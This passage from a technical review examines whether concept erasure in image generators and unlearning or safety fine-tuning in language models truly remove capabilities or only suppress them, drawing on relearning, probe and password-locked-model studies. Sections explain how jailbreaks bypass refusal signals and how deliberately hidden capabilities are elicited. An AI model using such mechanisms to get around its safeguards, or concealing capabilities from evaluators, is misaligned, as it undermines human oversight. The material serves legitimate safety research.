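| MACE | 4.2 | 39.1 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| UCE | 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.3 | 3.0 |

The actor Andrew Garfield was one of the erased celebrities. Portraits of ten other people contain no specific information about his face, so if the model draws him again after training on them, most of what it needs must have survived the edit. By this test, ESD only suppressed the model's ability to draw the celebrities. Some of the other rows are weaker evidence because the erasure had largely failed before the extra training began. After SalUn, for instance, the objects it was meant to erase were still recognisable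 in 83.1 percent of pictures.

The remaining tasks were to erase the character Iron Man and several kinds of unsafe content. Iron Man returned less often, appearing in 10 percent of pictures for ESD and at most 36.7 percent for any method. UCE had left most of the unsafe content in place, so the small rise in its rate, from 64.9 to 67.0 percent, isn't a sign of robustness. The researchers report results for only three methods on Stable Diffusion 2.1. The celebrity results there were similar, with ESD's rate rising from 29.1 to 92.9 percent and UCE's from 0.2 to 0.4 percent.

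Some resurgence can appear well before 1,000 steps, and after MACE had erased ten celebrities, 20 steps were enough. Erasing more concepts at once made them return more strongly with ESD, but made no clear difference with the other six methods. Occasionally, a fine-tuned model drew a car, which had been erased, when the prompt asked for an aeroplane. Suriyakumar and colleagues consider this especially worrying, but it happened in less than 1 percent of 2,000 prompts for every method.

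### Why unrelated pictures can undo an erasure

To explain resurgence, Suriyakumar and colleagues analyse a much simpler model, in which a single matrix W predicts the noise in a picture by multiplication. Erasing a concept means that W gives no output in the directions that belong to it, which form a subspace C. Fine-tuning changes W along the directions of its gradients, which span another subspace, S. If S overlaps with C, part of each update goes into the erased directions. The paper gives a lower bound on the size of that part of the gradient:

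‖P_C ∇L‖ ≥ 2 · √(1 − a) · √γ

P_C keeps only the component inside the erased subspace, and 1 − a is the weight of the noise in the mixture, as in the diffusion formula. The overlap γ runs from 0 to 1. If γ is 0.01 and a is 0.5, the bound is 2 × 0.71 × 0.1, or about 0.14, so even a slight overlap has some effect. A related bound implies that W can change a lot when the fine-tuning pictures vary little in the erased directions, because such pictures constrain W only weakly. Portraits of different actors have much in common, so training on some actors plausibly affects the directions for others.

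However, the linear model doesn't fully explain why a particular face returns. The paper defines γ as the smallest overlap of any fine-tuning direction with C, so a single direction at right angles to C makes γ zero, and the bound then guarantees nothing. Another problem is that the model represents erasure as a matrix with no output in the erased directions. Such a matrix can't predict noise there, and every training picture contains noise in every direction. Training on any pictures would therefore start to restore output in those directions, but that output need not resemble the erased concept. If Andrew Garfield's own face comes back, the edit probably never emptied those directions.

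Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Irreversible Machine Unlearning for Diffusion Models*, offer an explanation that better fits the return of erased concepts. Many erasure methods train with two terms, one that pushes the model away from the concept and one that preserves its other abilities. The first term never converges, and the second keeps the weights close to their pretrained values. When erasure stops, the weights have moved only a short distance, and ordinary training on other pictures moves them back.

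To test this, Yuan and colleagues trained a small diffusion model on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, with the class label as the prompt. They erased one class at a time and then trained the model on the other nine for up to 60,000 steps, only 6 percent of the original million. After 10,000 steps of erasure with SalUn, the erased class returned in 65 to 92 percent of pictures at its peak, depending on the class. After 20,000 steps, the range was 19 to 81 percent. Sfront, a variant of gradient ascent, did worst. The erased class returned in at least 96 percent of pictures, even when Sfront had visibly damaged the model's other pictures.

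They also erased Van Gogh's style from a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and then trained the model on generated pictures in other styles. After 1,000 steps of erasure with ESD, the style returned in every test picture, and after 5,000 steps it still returned in 91 percent. With SalUn, the same increase in steps reduced the rate from 78 to 9 percent.

Yuan and colleagues' own method, DiMUM, uses ordinary diffusion training to teach the model to draw something else for the erased label, such as birds for "automobile". With this kind of training, the weights can converge to a new stable point. After 20,000 steps of DiMUM, the erased classes returned in only 3 to 25 percent of pictures. But the researchers tested for automobiles using only the label, which the model now associates with birds. DiMUM may have made the suppression durable without removing the ability to draw cars.

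### Training on the concept itself

Liu and Zhang tested the erasure methods ESD and UCE on ten objects, using Stable Diffusion 1.4. In their DreamBooth test, they trained the edited model for 500 steps on a small set of pictures of the erased object. After ESD, an image classifier recognised the objects in 0.5 percent of pictures on average, and DreamBooth raised this to 47.0 percent. After UCE, the average rose from 11.2 to 58.3 percent. The figure for the unedited model was 74.9 percent.

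The averages combine very different results for different objects. After UCE, DreamBooth raised the score for churches from 25.0 to 78.5 percent, slightly above the original model's 77.0. But it lowered the score for golf balls from 68.5 to 15.0 percent, even though the training pictures were meant to restore them. Training on so few pictures can restore a concept or distort it.

For five artistic styles, Liu and Zhang used a CLIP similarity score instead of a classifier, and the results are hard to interpret. The original model scored 0.226 for Caravaggio. ESD lowered the score to 0.099, and DreamBooth then raised it to 0.971, so DreamBooth did more than restore what the model had lost.

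Three pictures per concept can be enough for much higher recovery rates. In *LURE*, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026) used UCE to erase four objects at once and then trained the model on three examples of each. French horns and golf balls went from nearly 0 to 100 percent, parachutes to 95.8 and English springer spaniels to 92.0. However, the method includes a separate network, trained on real pictures of the concepts, which accepts an output only if it identifies the right object. In a comparison on three concepts, plain joint training on the example pictures recovered parachutes in 69.4 percent of cases, spaniels in 9.6 and tench in 13.2, compared with 95.8, 92.0 and 69.6 for the full method. The high figures therefore reflect the more elaborate training method and the filter as well as the edited generator, which makes them weaker evidence of what UCE left behind.

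Without a never-trained control, none of these tests can separate recovery from new learning.

### Reversing the erasure objective

Where ESD subtracts the concept from its training target, Liu and Zhang's other test adds it:

target = ε(z, c*) + γ · [ε(z, c) − ε(z, ∅)]

Here c is the erased concept, such as "a photo of a church", c* is a broader one, such as "a photo of a building", and γ is now the strength of the push towards the concept. After about 200 training steps, the average for ESD rose from 0.5 to 76.7 percent, slightly above the unedited model's average. For UCE it rose from 11.2 to 48.8 percent in the object-by-object results, although the paper's text gives 59.03 percent.

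The paper's notation leaves unclear which model calculates the target, and this matters a great deal. In the earlier example, ESD lowered the prediction for "church" to 0.1 and left the unconditional prediction at 0.2. If the edited model calculates the target, the bracket is −0.1, and adding it would push the picture further away from churches. The nearly complete recovery after ESD is easier to explain if the original model supplied the target. But then the edited model was learning to imitate a model that could still draw churches, and the test might also work on a model that had never learned to draw them.

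Tae, Zhang and colleagues (2026) state in *Concept Score Relearning* that their training target comes from the original model. Their method, CSR, has a frozen copy of that model generate 40 pictures of the concept. It then trains the edited model to match the copy's prediction for the concept, exaggerated as in classifier-free guidance. CSR needs no outside photographs, but the frozen copy gives it a complete source of information about the concept.

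The success of relearning depends on the pictures as well as the targets. Tae and colleagues tested this on a category of unsafe images erased with ESD, replacing the 40 pictures with unrelated ones and keeping the rest of the method. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the success rate fell from 33.0 to 10.5 percent. On FLUX.1-dev, a version of Flux, it fell from 38.3 to 2.8 percent, about the same as before any relearning.

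### Newer generators

Most of the evidence on relearning comes from older generators with a U-Net, such as Stable Diffusion. Flux is a transformer, and it predicts the difference between the noise and the clean picture instead of the noise alone. It also processes the prompt and the image together in the same attention layers, with no separate cross-attention layers. So a pattern found in Stable Diffusion might not hold for Flux.

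Jiang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Erased, But Not Forgotten*, found that erasure methods on Flux work largely by reducing the image's attention to the erased word. Their relearning method, ReFlux, trains a small set of additional weights (3.57 megabytes) to raise that attention again. It also reverses the erasure objective and is designed to preserve the rest of the picture. When they tested it on EraseAnything, an erasure method designed for Flux, the rate for everyday things such as cars and soccer rose from 25.4 to 95.3 percent.

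The celebrity results are better evidence of suppression. When training used only the reversed objective, a recognition model identified the erased celebrities in 67.1 percent of pictures. Adding the attention term raised this to 88.4 percent. That term contains no information about anyone's face and only makes the image respond more strongly to a name, so the additional recognizable faces probably came from knowledge that the training had made accessible again.

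Tae and colleagues applied CSR to both kinds of generator. The table gives the percentage of successful pictures after erasure with ESD and again after CSR. A picture in an artist's style counts as successful if a classifier's top three guesses, out of 129, include that artist.

| Erased concept | Stable Diffusion 1.4, before | Stable Diffusion 1.4, after | FLUX.1-dev, before | FLUX.1-dev, after |
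|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh's style | 4 | 36 | 0 | 12 |
| Picasso's style | 6 | 84 | 12 | 44 |
| Everyday things | 1 | 56 | 10 | 51 |

Erased concepts returned in both Stable Diffusion and Flux, though less often in Flux. The researchers trained all of Stable Diffusion's U-Net for 500 steps but only about a fifth of Flux's transformer for 200 steps, so the difference doesn't show that erasure is more thorough in Flux.

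The two studies also disagree about ReFlux. When Tae and colleagues ran it on Flux after EraseAnything, the rate for everyday things fell from 16.0 to 11.1 percent, whereas Jiang and colleagues had reported 95.3. Differences in implementation or evaluation could explain the gap, but it is so large that comparing absolute rates between the papers means little. The studies agree that reversing the objective can bring concepts back in a transformer. Neither tested UCE or whether training on unrelated pictures also brings concepts back.

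### UCE changes places

UCE looked like one of the shallowest methods in tests with probes, but it resisted unrelated training better than any other method Suriyakumar and colleagues tested. The table compares UCE and ESD on Stable Diffusion 1.4 by the percentage of pictures that showed the erased concept before and after each intervention.

| Intervention | UCE, before | UCE, after | ESD, before | ESD, after |
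|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned vector, 13 objects and styles (Lu and colleagues, ESD-x) | 4.4 | 71.2 | 3.6 | 65.9 |
| Unrelated training, 100 celebrities (Suriyakumar and colleagues) | 0.1 | 0.4 | 14.4 | 95.0 |
| Unrelated training, three objects (Suriyakumar and colleagues) | 2.3 | 3.0 | 19.2 | 99.0 |
| DreamBooth, ten objects (Liu and Zhang) | 11.2 | 58.3 | 0.5 | 47.0 |
| Reversed objective, ten objects (Liu and Zhang) | 11.2 | 48.8 | 0.5 | 76.7 |

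Suriyakumar and colleagues suggest that UCE resists resurgence because it maps a name directly to something more general, such as "a person", and changes only the cross-attention layers. Most of the other models received only small add-on weights during fine-tuning. When these add-ons produced no resurgence in UCE, the researchers gave it a harder test by training its full set of weights, and it still resisted.

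The earlier example with three words shows how an edit can be both shallow and durable. UCE redirected "church" to a gable, while "chapel" still produced a steeple. Suppose someone now trains the edited matrix on pictures of barns. A gradient step changes a matrix in proportion to the prompt's vector:

ΔW = −r · g · cᵀ

Here r is the step size, and g is the direction of change in the matrix's output that increases the error. For "barn", c is (0, 1, 0), so training changes only the second column of the matrix. The first column, which determines the output for "church", stays the same no matter how many barns the model is trained on. The knowledge of steeples also stays in place, and a tester who searches for a vector will still find "chapel".

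Real prompt vectors overlap, so training on one name can affect another. But UCE preserves the outputs for other names, so further training has little to correct. ESD's training is less precise and may alter directions that many names share. Training on other celebrities would then repair those directions for everyone, including the erased people. This would explain the difference between the methods, but nobody has tested it directly.

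Some of the reversal could come from the choice of concepts. Lu and colleagues erased objects and styles, while the largest gap in the other study concerns celebrities. A name such as "Andrew Garfield" refers to one person and may be easy to redirect, whereas a garbage truck can appear under many descriptions. UCE also held up when Suriyakumar and colleagues erased cars, ships and birds, which makes this explanation less likely, but Lu and colleagues used different objects. Liu and Zhang's ten objects include nine of Lu and colleagues' ten. UCE scores higher than ESD after DreamBooth and lower after the reversed objective, but the DreamBooth difference is mostly because UCE started higher, since both methods gained about 47 percentage points. Nobody has yet run a learned-vector search and unrelated training on the same edited models and concepts.

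If the reversal holds up, no single relearning score can place a method on a scale from suppressed to removed. The ratio e/n divides the steps an edited model needs to relearn a concept (e) by the steps a never-trained control needs to learn it (n). A model that has never seen Andrew Garfield won't learn his face from portraits of other people, so n is infinite. After ESD, his face can return in a finite number of steps, so the ratio is 0. After UCE, it hardly returns within the budget, so the edited model shows almost no advantage over the control. This test alone would suggest that UCE removed his face, even though learned vectors readily bring back other concepts after UCE.

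Gradient ascent may have the opposite problem. It resisted Lu and colleagues' probes better than any other method, yet classes erased with Sfront returned almost completely after training on the other classes. Sfront isn't identical to the gradient ascent method that Lu and colleagues tested, and the models differ greatly in size. But an edit could prevent every prompt and starting noise from producing the concept while moving the weights only a short way from their original values, so that further training could easily restore it.

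## What comparable tests find in language models

Unlearning is a closer counterpart to concept erasure than refusal training is, because it is meant to change what the model knows. If a test recovers an answer after unlearning, that is evidence against the method. Refusal training is designed to suppress answers, so recovering one shows only that the safeguard was weak.

### A wrapper around an old capability

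In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) concluded that fine-tuning usually adds a "wrapper", a small and localised change on top of a capability the model already has. If the pretrained model computes f(x), the fine-tuned model computes g(f(x)), where g is the wrapper.

In their main example, they pretrained small transformers to count letters in strings. In one version, 99.9 percent of the counting examples involved counting a's and 0.1 percent involved counting b's. They then fine-tuned the model to count b's, using strings that always contained exactly one more b than a. A model can get all of these strings right by counting a's and adding one, in which case the addition is a wrapper around the underlying capability of counting a's.

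After fine-tuning at a low learning rate, deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored the model's ability to count a's and made it worse at its new task. This is good evidence of suppression because deleting neurons adds very little information. The researchers chose the neurons using examples of counting a's, but choosing 15 neurons can hardly teach a network to count.

Jain and colleagues also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a layer's activations, and in most settings it could still find the number of a's. This is weaker evidence, since a layer can contain information that the rest of the network doesn't use. Barez and colleagues caution that the presence of information in a network needs careful interpretation. Under Jain and colleagues' definition, a model has a capability if a linear readout at some layer gives the right answer, even if the model can't produce that answer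 as output.

Their relearning test, which they call reverse fine-tuning, trained the model to count a's again. The control, a model that had learned to count b's and then had to learn to count a's, needed about 4,500 steps to reach perfect accuracy, and reached it only at the higher learning rate. The fine-tuned model counted a's again after 100 to 1,000 steps if its pretraining had included plenty of b's, and after about 3,000 steps if it had included almost none.

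Dividing by the control's 4,500 steps gives ratios of 0.02 to 0.22 when there were plenty of b's and 0.67 when there were almost none. The 0.67 is closer to removal than to suppression, so even in this toy setting the old capability didn't always survive intact.

### Stories without twists

The same researchers ran a more realistic test on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. They pretrained small language models to write stories with requested features, such as foreshadowing or a plot twist, and then fine-tuned them to stop writing twists. As a control, they trained a model only on stories without twists. They then trained all the models to write a twist and used a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 classifier to check whether the stories contained one. The table gives the percentage of stories with a twist for models fine-tuned at the higher learning rate.

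| Model | Before relearning | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 44 | 81 | 81 | 82 |
| Filtering and randomisation | 12 | 56 | 69 | 75 |
| Filtering and mix-and-match | 31 | 88 | 50 | 75 |
| Never-trained control | 12 | 31 | 44 | 81 |

The second row is the most informative. After filtering and randomisation, the model wrote twists no more often than the control did, so judging by its stories alone, it might seem to have lost the capability. But it relearned faster than the control, which suggests that some of the capability had survived. By 3,000 steps the difference had gone, so a test run only then would have missed it.

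The percentages are rough. Nearly all are multiples of one sixteenth, so each may come from only about 16 stories; 56 and 31 percent would then be nine stories and five stories. The training loss is better evidence. In the fine-tuned models, it fell quickly, within 30 to 300 steps, to a level the control never reached.

The control model had no twists in its training data, but before relearning, the classifier still counted 12 percent of the model's stories as having one. The churches that remained after UCE lacked this kind of baseline.

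### How safety fine-tuning separates requests

In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) looked more closely at training that teaches a model to refuse. Whether a request is unsafe often depends on the combination of task and object. Designing a bicycle and describing the history of bombs are harmless, but designing a bomb is not. The researchers imitated this with artificial strings and tasks that simply substituted one symbol for another. They labelled certain combinations of task and string "unsafe" and trained the model to answer those with a null symbol.

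One study compared three training methods: supervised fine-tuning on refusals, direct preference optimisation (which trains on pairs of better and worse answers), and a form of unlearning that also pushes the model away from unwanted answers. All three made safe and unsafe inputs form separate clusters in the network's activations, and the stronger methods separated them more clearly. The unlearning method therefore worked in much the same way as refusal training, and calling it "unlearning" is not evidence that it removed anything.

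To see where the clusters came from, the researchers examined how safety fine-tuning changed a weight matrix W into W + ΔW. They found that ΔW responds strongly to unsafe inputs and hardly at all to safe ones. Its output is also nearly orthogonal to any output of W.

A small example shows why this combination suggests suppression. Suppose a layer receives two numbers, one for the content of a request and one for a warning signal. For an unsafe request, (3, 1), W passes on only the content, giving (3, 0), and ΔW passes on only the warning, giving (0, 1). Their sum, (3, 1), still contains the content of the request, but later layers respond to the 1 by refusing. For a safe request with the same content, (3, 0), the output is (3, 0) both before and after safety training.

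The example also suggests how a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around refusal, might work. If the prompt keeps the content but doesn't set off the warning, the layer receives (3, 0) and the model answers. In the experiments, successful jailbreaks produced activations close to those of safe inputs, and ΔW had little effect on these activations. After preference optimisation at the higher learning rate, jailbreaks succeeded between 31.5 and 97.2 percent of the time, depending on their type. When a jailbreak succeeded, the model performed the forbidden task, so it must have kept the capability.

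Most of this evidence comes from small models and artificial strings. Similar clusters and weight changes appeared in Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B, in tests using 500 safe and unsafe instructions. The weight analysis covers individual layers, but a change's effects can differ after passing through the rest of the network.

### More than one refusal signal

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, published the same year, found that refusal in many chat models depends on a low-dimensional internal signal. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) also reports such a signal in the newer Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. But the idea of a single direction now looks too simple. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of requests that are unsafe, unclear or beyond the model's abilities. It found that each kind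 had its own direction, though they shared a core of common features.

A jailbreak can stop a model from refusing a request that it still represents as harmful. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in many languages, describes 2025 work by Zhao and colleagues that found separate signals for harmfulness and refusal. This doesn't fit easily with Jain and colleagues' finding that jailbreaks resemble safe inputs, although the two findings may hold for different jailbreaks or different positions in the text. In either case, refusal is a separate step that can fail while the model's other processing of the request continues.

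Further training can also suppress refusal itself. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied versions of Llama-2 and Gemma 2 that had received extra training in medicine, law or finance. Such training can weaken refusal even when all the data are harmless. An automated search for jailbreaks succeeded 31 percent of the time on the medical version of Llama-2. Strengthening the original model's refusal signal in the medical model's weights lowered the rate to 4 percent, while strengthening the medical model's own refusal signal lowered it only to 25 percent.

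So the later layers of the medical model could still respond to the original signal. As with SAE-Audit, this doesn't show that the network still produces the signal at full strength.

### Unlearning that reverses

Tests of unlearning bear more directly on removal. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICML 2026) mainly tested Yi-6B and Qwen2.5-7B, and repeated some tests on Llama-3 and Qwen3 models. In the main experiments, the models had to forget computer code and abstracts of scientific papers. The researchers made either a single request to forget or a series of up to 100, then retrained the models and measured what the models recovered.

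They classify the results by whether the model also lost what it should have kept and whether further training restored what it had forgotten. The ideal is a permanent loss of only the chosen material. After a single removal request, the models usually forgot only a little and recovered most of it. After many requests, the result depended strongly on the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights.

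The table shows accuracy on the forgotten texts after 100 requests using gradient ascent. Accuracy here presumably means the percentage of tokens the model predicts correctly. The lower learning rate was 5 or 6 millionths and the higher one was 30 or 50 millionths, depending on the model.

| Model | Original | Unlearned, lower rate | Relearned, lower rate | Unlearned, higher rate | Relearned, higher rate |
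|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B | 78.9 | 9.1 | 80.0 | 0.0 | 2.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 76.4 | 0.4 | 76.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 78.3 | 0.5 | 79.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

At the lower rate, relearning reversed seemingly complete forgetting (a score near zero) in all three models. At the higher rate, relearning had almost no effect, but this wasn't successful removal, because accuracy on the texts the models should have kept also fell to zero or nearly zero and stayed there. Like the generator with scrambled weights, these models are worse than a control never trained on the forgotten texts, which could presumably learn them.

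The recoveries at the lower rate are also less clear than they look. Accuracy on the kept texts had collapsed too, in Yi-6B from 65.5 to 6.2 percent, and relearning brought it back to 65.0. Much of the recovery may therefore be the return of general language ability. The models were also retrained on the forgotten texts themselves. Because some ended up above their original accuracy, Xu and colleagues suggest that unlearning followed by relearning can improve a model's representations, but extra training on the test texts could explain the gains equally well.

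Results with other training data help distinguish between these explanations. In another Yi-6B run, accuracy had fallen to zero. Relearning on a tenth of the forgotten texts restored it to 67.3 percent, but the same amount of kept or unrelated text left it near zero. With ten times as much text, accuracy reached 79.2 percent using the forgotten texts, 75.9 percent using the kept texts and 65.7 percent using unrelated text.

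Unrelated text can't teach a model the content of particular abstracts, just as portraits of other people can't teach a generator Andrew Garfield's face. But token accuracy is much weaker evidence of retained knowledge than a recognizable face, because a language model that knows English and some science can predict many of the words in an abstract it has never seen. Measuring how much of the 65.7 percent reflects knowledge of the forgotten texts would require a comparison with a model trained on everything except those texts.

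The mathematics experiment is more persuasive because it tests a skill. After six requests to forget mathematical problems, Qwen2.5-7B's score on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, fell from 80.1 percent to zero. Retraining the model on the forgotten problems raised the score to 83.2 percent. So little training probably did not teach the model mathematics from scratch. After 100 requests at a slightly higher learning rate, the score stayed at zero.

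Four unlearning methods more selective than gradient ascent also left recoverable knowledge. At the lowest learning rate, they reduced accuracy on the forgotten texts to between 36 and 49 percent while keeping it between 53 and 59 percent on the other texts. Relearning restored accuracy on the forgotten texts to between 75 and 80 percent. Repair of general damage explains less of this recovery than of the recovery after gradient ascent, because these models had kept most of their accuracy on other texts.

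### When probes fail and retraining works

For gradient ascent in image generators, the probe results and the further-training results came from different models, but Xu and colleagues ran both kinds of test on the same edited version of Yi-6B. They reworded the inputs, added a jailbreak prompt, supplied five examples of the forgotten texts, and stored the weights at lower numerical precision, which sometimes undoes unlearning. None of these raised accuracy above 0.03 percent, but relearning through further training raised it to 78.2 percent.

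This confirms that a model can fail every probe and still recover with training. But the failed probes are weak evidence about the forgotten knowledge in particular, because accuracy was already zero before any probing and the model probably could not produce sensible text of any kind. A better comparison would use a model that still writes normally about other subjects.

The researchers came closest to a permanent, targeted loss with a method that changes only the most influential weights. In Qwen3-8B-Base, it lowered accuracy on the texts to be forgotten from 78.3 to 48.5 percent, and retraining on unrelated text raised it only to 53.2 percent. In Llama-3-8B, accuracy fell from 76.4 to 42.6 percent and recovered to 49.8 percent. The method also lowered accuracy by 6 to 10 percentage points on texts the models should have kept.

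Xu and colleagues describe this forgetting as "seemingly irreversible", and they are right to say "seemingly". In their main experiments, retraining on even a tenth of the forgotten texts restored performance, but in this case they retrained only on kept or unrelated data. As with UCE, a failure to recover after training on unrelated data may mean only that such training doesn't restore the knowledge that remains in the model.

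### Distance from the original model

Relearning tests take time, so a way to predict from a model's activations whether it will recover would be useful. Xu and colleagues used four measures. Two use principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a layer's activations vary most. One shows whether the main direction has turned, and the other shows how far the average activation has moved. The third, centered kernel alignment, shows whether inputs that produced similar activations before unlearning still do. The fourth, Fisher information, estimates how sensitive the model's predictions are to each weight.

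They summarise the movement in a single number:

d = (1/L) · Σ ‖pᵢ(new) − pᵢ(original)‖

L is the number of layers, and pᵢ is the position of layer i's average activation along the two main directions. If the average moves by 3 along one direction and 4 along the other, that layer contributes a distance of 5.

In Yi-6B, the distance separated models that would recover from models that wouldn't before any relearning. It averaged 11.5 in the first group and 133.2 in the second, although accuracy on the forgotten texts was very low in both. A change near the output can greatly affect accuracy while leaving most of the network unchanged. For example, if the correct token has a score of 2 and its only rival has a score of 1, the correct token has a probability of 73 percent. Lowering its score to 0 reduces that probability to 27 percent, so the model now gets the token wrong, even though the earlier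 layers may not have changed at all.

But the distance means different things in different models, so no single threshold would correctly classify both Qwen3-14B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. After gradient ascent moved Qwen3-14B a distance of 40.4, it recovered almost completely, from 48.4 to 77.0 percent. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, unlearned by another method, had moved only 1.3 but recovered only from 20.6 to 43.6 percent.

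A more basic problem is that unlearning can move a model far from the original without bringing it closer to one that never learned the material. In *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?*, Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026) compared eight unlearning methods with retraining in image classifiers and found this problem with some of them. When they tested the classifiers on pictures of flowers from another collection, the original model lacked fewer of the retrained models' features than any unlearned model did. Its discrepancy score was 0.049, while the unlearned models' scores ranged from 0.050 to 0.160.

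Dolgova and colleagues also prove that two models with identical outputs can disagree after a single training step if their features differ. Relearning tests can therefore expose differences that output tests miss. Such a difference may be a remnant of the forgotten data, but it may also arise because the unlearned model lacks features that retraining would have produced. They show that retraining after deleting even a small part of the data can produce features that the original model never had.

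### A capability planted on purpose

In most of these experiments, the tester doesn't know how much of the capability remained before the recovery test. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, avoided this uncertainty by hiding a capability themselves. They trained a model to imitate a strong model when the prompt contained a password and a much weaker one when it didn't. For programming, the strong model was a fine-tuned version of Deepseek-7B and the weak one was based on Pythia-1B. Without the password, the model programs poorly, but the researchers can enter the password to measure its full ability.

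Greenblatt and colleagues then trained the locked model further without the password. For programming and mathematics, a single worked solution was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 solutions worked little better than four. Recovering performance on multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. The researchers suggest that a one-letter answer gives the model less to learn from than a complete solution.

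These recoveries are easier to interpret than those from DreamBooth. One solved problem contains very little of what it takes to program, so when a model goes from poor to good programming after seeing one, it must already have had most of the ability. Language models are better test systems in this respect, because their skills can involve much more than is contained in the examples that restore them.

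Recovery also spread beyond the subject of the training examples. Training on one area of mathematics restored performance in the others, and recovery carried over between programming and mathematics when both were locked. This often happened even when the areas had different passwords. On two of the four main tasks, even training on the weak model's answers slightly improved accuracy, which the researchers call surprising. This resembles the return of erased celebrities after training on portraits of other people.

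Recovery was incomplete in some cases. When the researchers trained models to explain mistakes in computer code, the standard examples never restored full performance. Examples written by the strong model worked much better, probably because the locked model could imitate them more easily. Training on answers from Llama-7B, a weaker model, also left performance well below the level reached with the password.

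Reinforcement learning was less reliable than worked examples. In this test, the model produced its own answers and was told only which were correct. It recovered most of the programming ability, but did worse in mathematics when the locked model imitated Pythia-1B, because the model almost never produced a correct solution to reward. The password did bring out the mathematical ability, so a recovery test can fail even when the capability is present. Tests on image generators could fail in the same way.

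To test whether the lock was shallow because they had added it by fine-tuning, the researchers trained small models with 18 million parameters from scratch, with the lock present from the start. The task was to apply a sequence of simple functions to a row of digits. These models needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as models locked by fine-tuning, but the total was still small.

A password is also a very simple condition, and real safety training may hide capabilities in more complicated ways. The researchers had trained the strong model specifically for each task, which may have made the hidden ability unusually easy to bring out. They made no special effort to protect the lock against jailbreaks. The results therefore show how little training can undo one kind of suppression, but not how much it would take to undo a chatbot's refusals or the effects of an unlearning method.

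### Image tests and their nearest counterparts

The table pairs the tests on image generators with the closest tests on language models. Few pairs match exactly, and some tests have no counterpart in the studies described here.

| Image test | Nearest language-model test | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Learned vector in the prompt | Jain and colleagues (2024) added learned vectors to the input | They tested refusal, mostly in small models |
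| Adversarial prompt | Xu and colleagues used rewording and a jailbreak prompt | They didn't search for a prompt suited to each model |
| Chosen starting noise | None | Ordinary language models don't start from noise |
| Completing part of a picture | Xu and colleagues put five forgotten texts in the prompt | The texts were examples, not unfinished outputs |
| Extra randomness | Chhabra and colleagues changed how the program picks tokens | They tested refusal, not lost knowledge |
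| Steering with a classifier | None | No study here guides text in this way |
| Injecting internal features | Chhabra and colleagues strengthened a refusal signal | The signal restores refusal, not a forbidden capability |
| Training on unrelated pictures | Xu and colleagues trained on unrelated text | The unlearned model had lost its general abilities too |
| Training on a few pictures of the concept | Greenblatt and colleagues trained on one or a few solutions | A solution contains little of the skill |
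| Imitating the unedited generator | Greenblatt and colleagues trained on the strong model's answers | The hidden capability was certainly present |
| Retrained control, as in *UNO* | Jain and colleagues (2023) trained a model without plot twists | The models were small and the stories simple |
| None (small blue circles come closest) | Greenblatt and colleagues hid a capability behind a password | Nobody had deliberately hidden the circles |

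## Recovering a capability or teaching it anew

The main objection to recovery tests is that they may teach the capability instead of uncovering it. Many of them give the edited generator information about the missing concept. Relearning tests often use pictures of it, learned vectors are fitted to such pictures, and SAE-Audit injects directions from the original model. A church that appears afterwards could come from the edited model's weights, from what the tester supplied, or from both. Textual inversion and DreamBooth began as ways to add new things to a generator, so they may be adding churches too.

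A test can supply the information a model needs to pass it, as an experiment with language models shows. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models on text from which they had filtered out a specialised area of biology. The models did poorly on questions about it from memory, but well when the prompt included a passage with the answer. Nobody would take the good answers as evidence that the models had kept the knowledge, because the researchers had tried to prevent them from acquiring it. Mistaking supplied information for kept knowledge is much easier when the input is a vector or a pattern of noise, which people can't read.

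To check whether retraining recovered a concept or taught it anew, testers can run the same test on a model that never learned the concept. They can also test the edited model on something the retraining didn't cover.

### Fifty steps

Suppose someone erases churches from a generator and then retrains it on pictures of churches. After 50 steps, a detector finds a church in 70 percent of the generator's pictures. The table uses invented numbers to compare two possible never-trained controls that also reach 70 percent.

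| Steps the control needs | Ratio e/n | Steps the edited model saved | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.83 | 10 | Mostly or entirely new learning |
| 2,000 | 0.025 | 1,950 | Most of the capability survived the edit |

Even the 10 steps saved in the first row may be due to chance. If five controls with different random starting points needed between 45 and 75 steps, the edited model would fall within their range. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026), a study of image classifiers, accounts for this variation by comparing unlearned networks with ten networks retrained without the data. It sets aside an eleventh retrained network to check that a network that never saw the data would pass the test.

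It also helps to know how quickly a suppressed model relearns a concept. Suppose researchers edit only a generator's text encoder, as in the Eiffel Tower experiment, and the generator then needs 40 steps to connect a word to churches again. If the never-trained control needs 60, only 20 steps separate clear suppression from complete removal, which makes the two hard to distinguish. They would be much easier to distinguish if the control needed 2,000 steps. Researchers would therefore do better to erase concepts that a never-trained model learns slowly.

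Both controls could be correct for the same edited model. A generator trained without churches but with castles and town halls might learn churches in 60 steps, while one trained without any tall stone buildings might need 2,000. Comparing the edited model with the first generator shows whether it kept anything specific to churches, while comparing it with the second also counts its general knowledge of towers and arches.

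The number of steps depends on the chosen target score as well. Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, instead add up the remaining error over the whole of retraining:

delay = Σ [error after t steps − final error], for t from 0 to K

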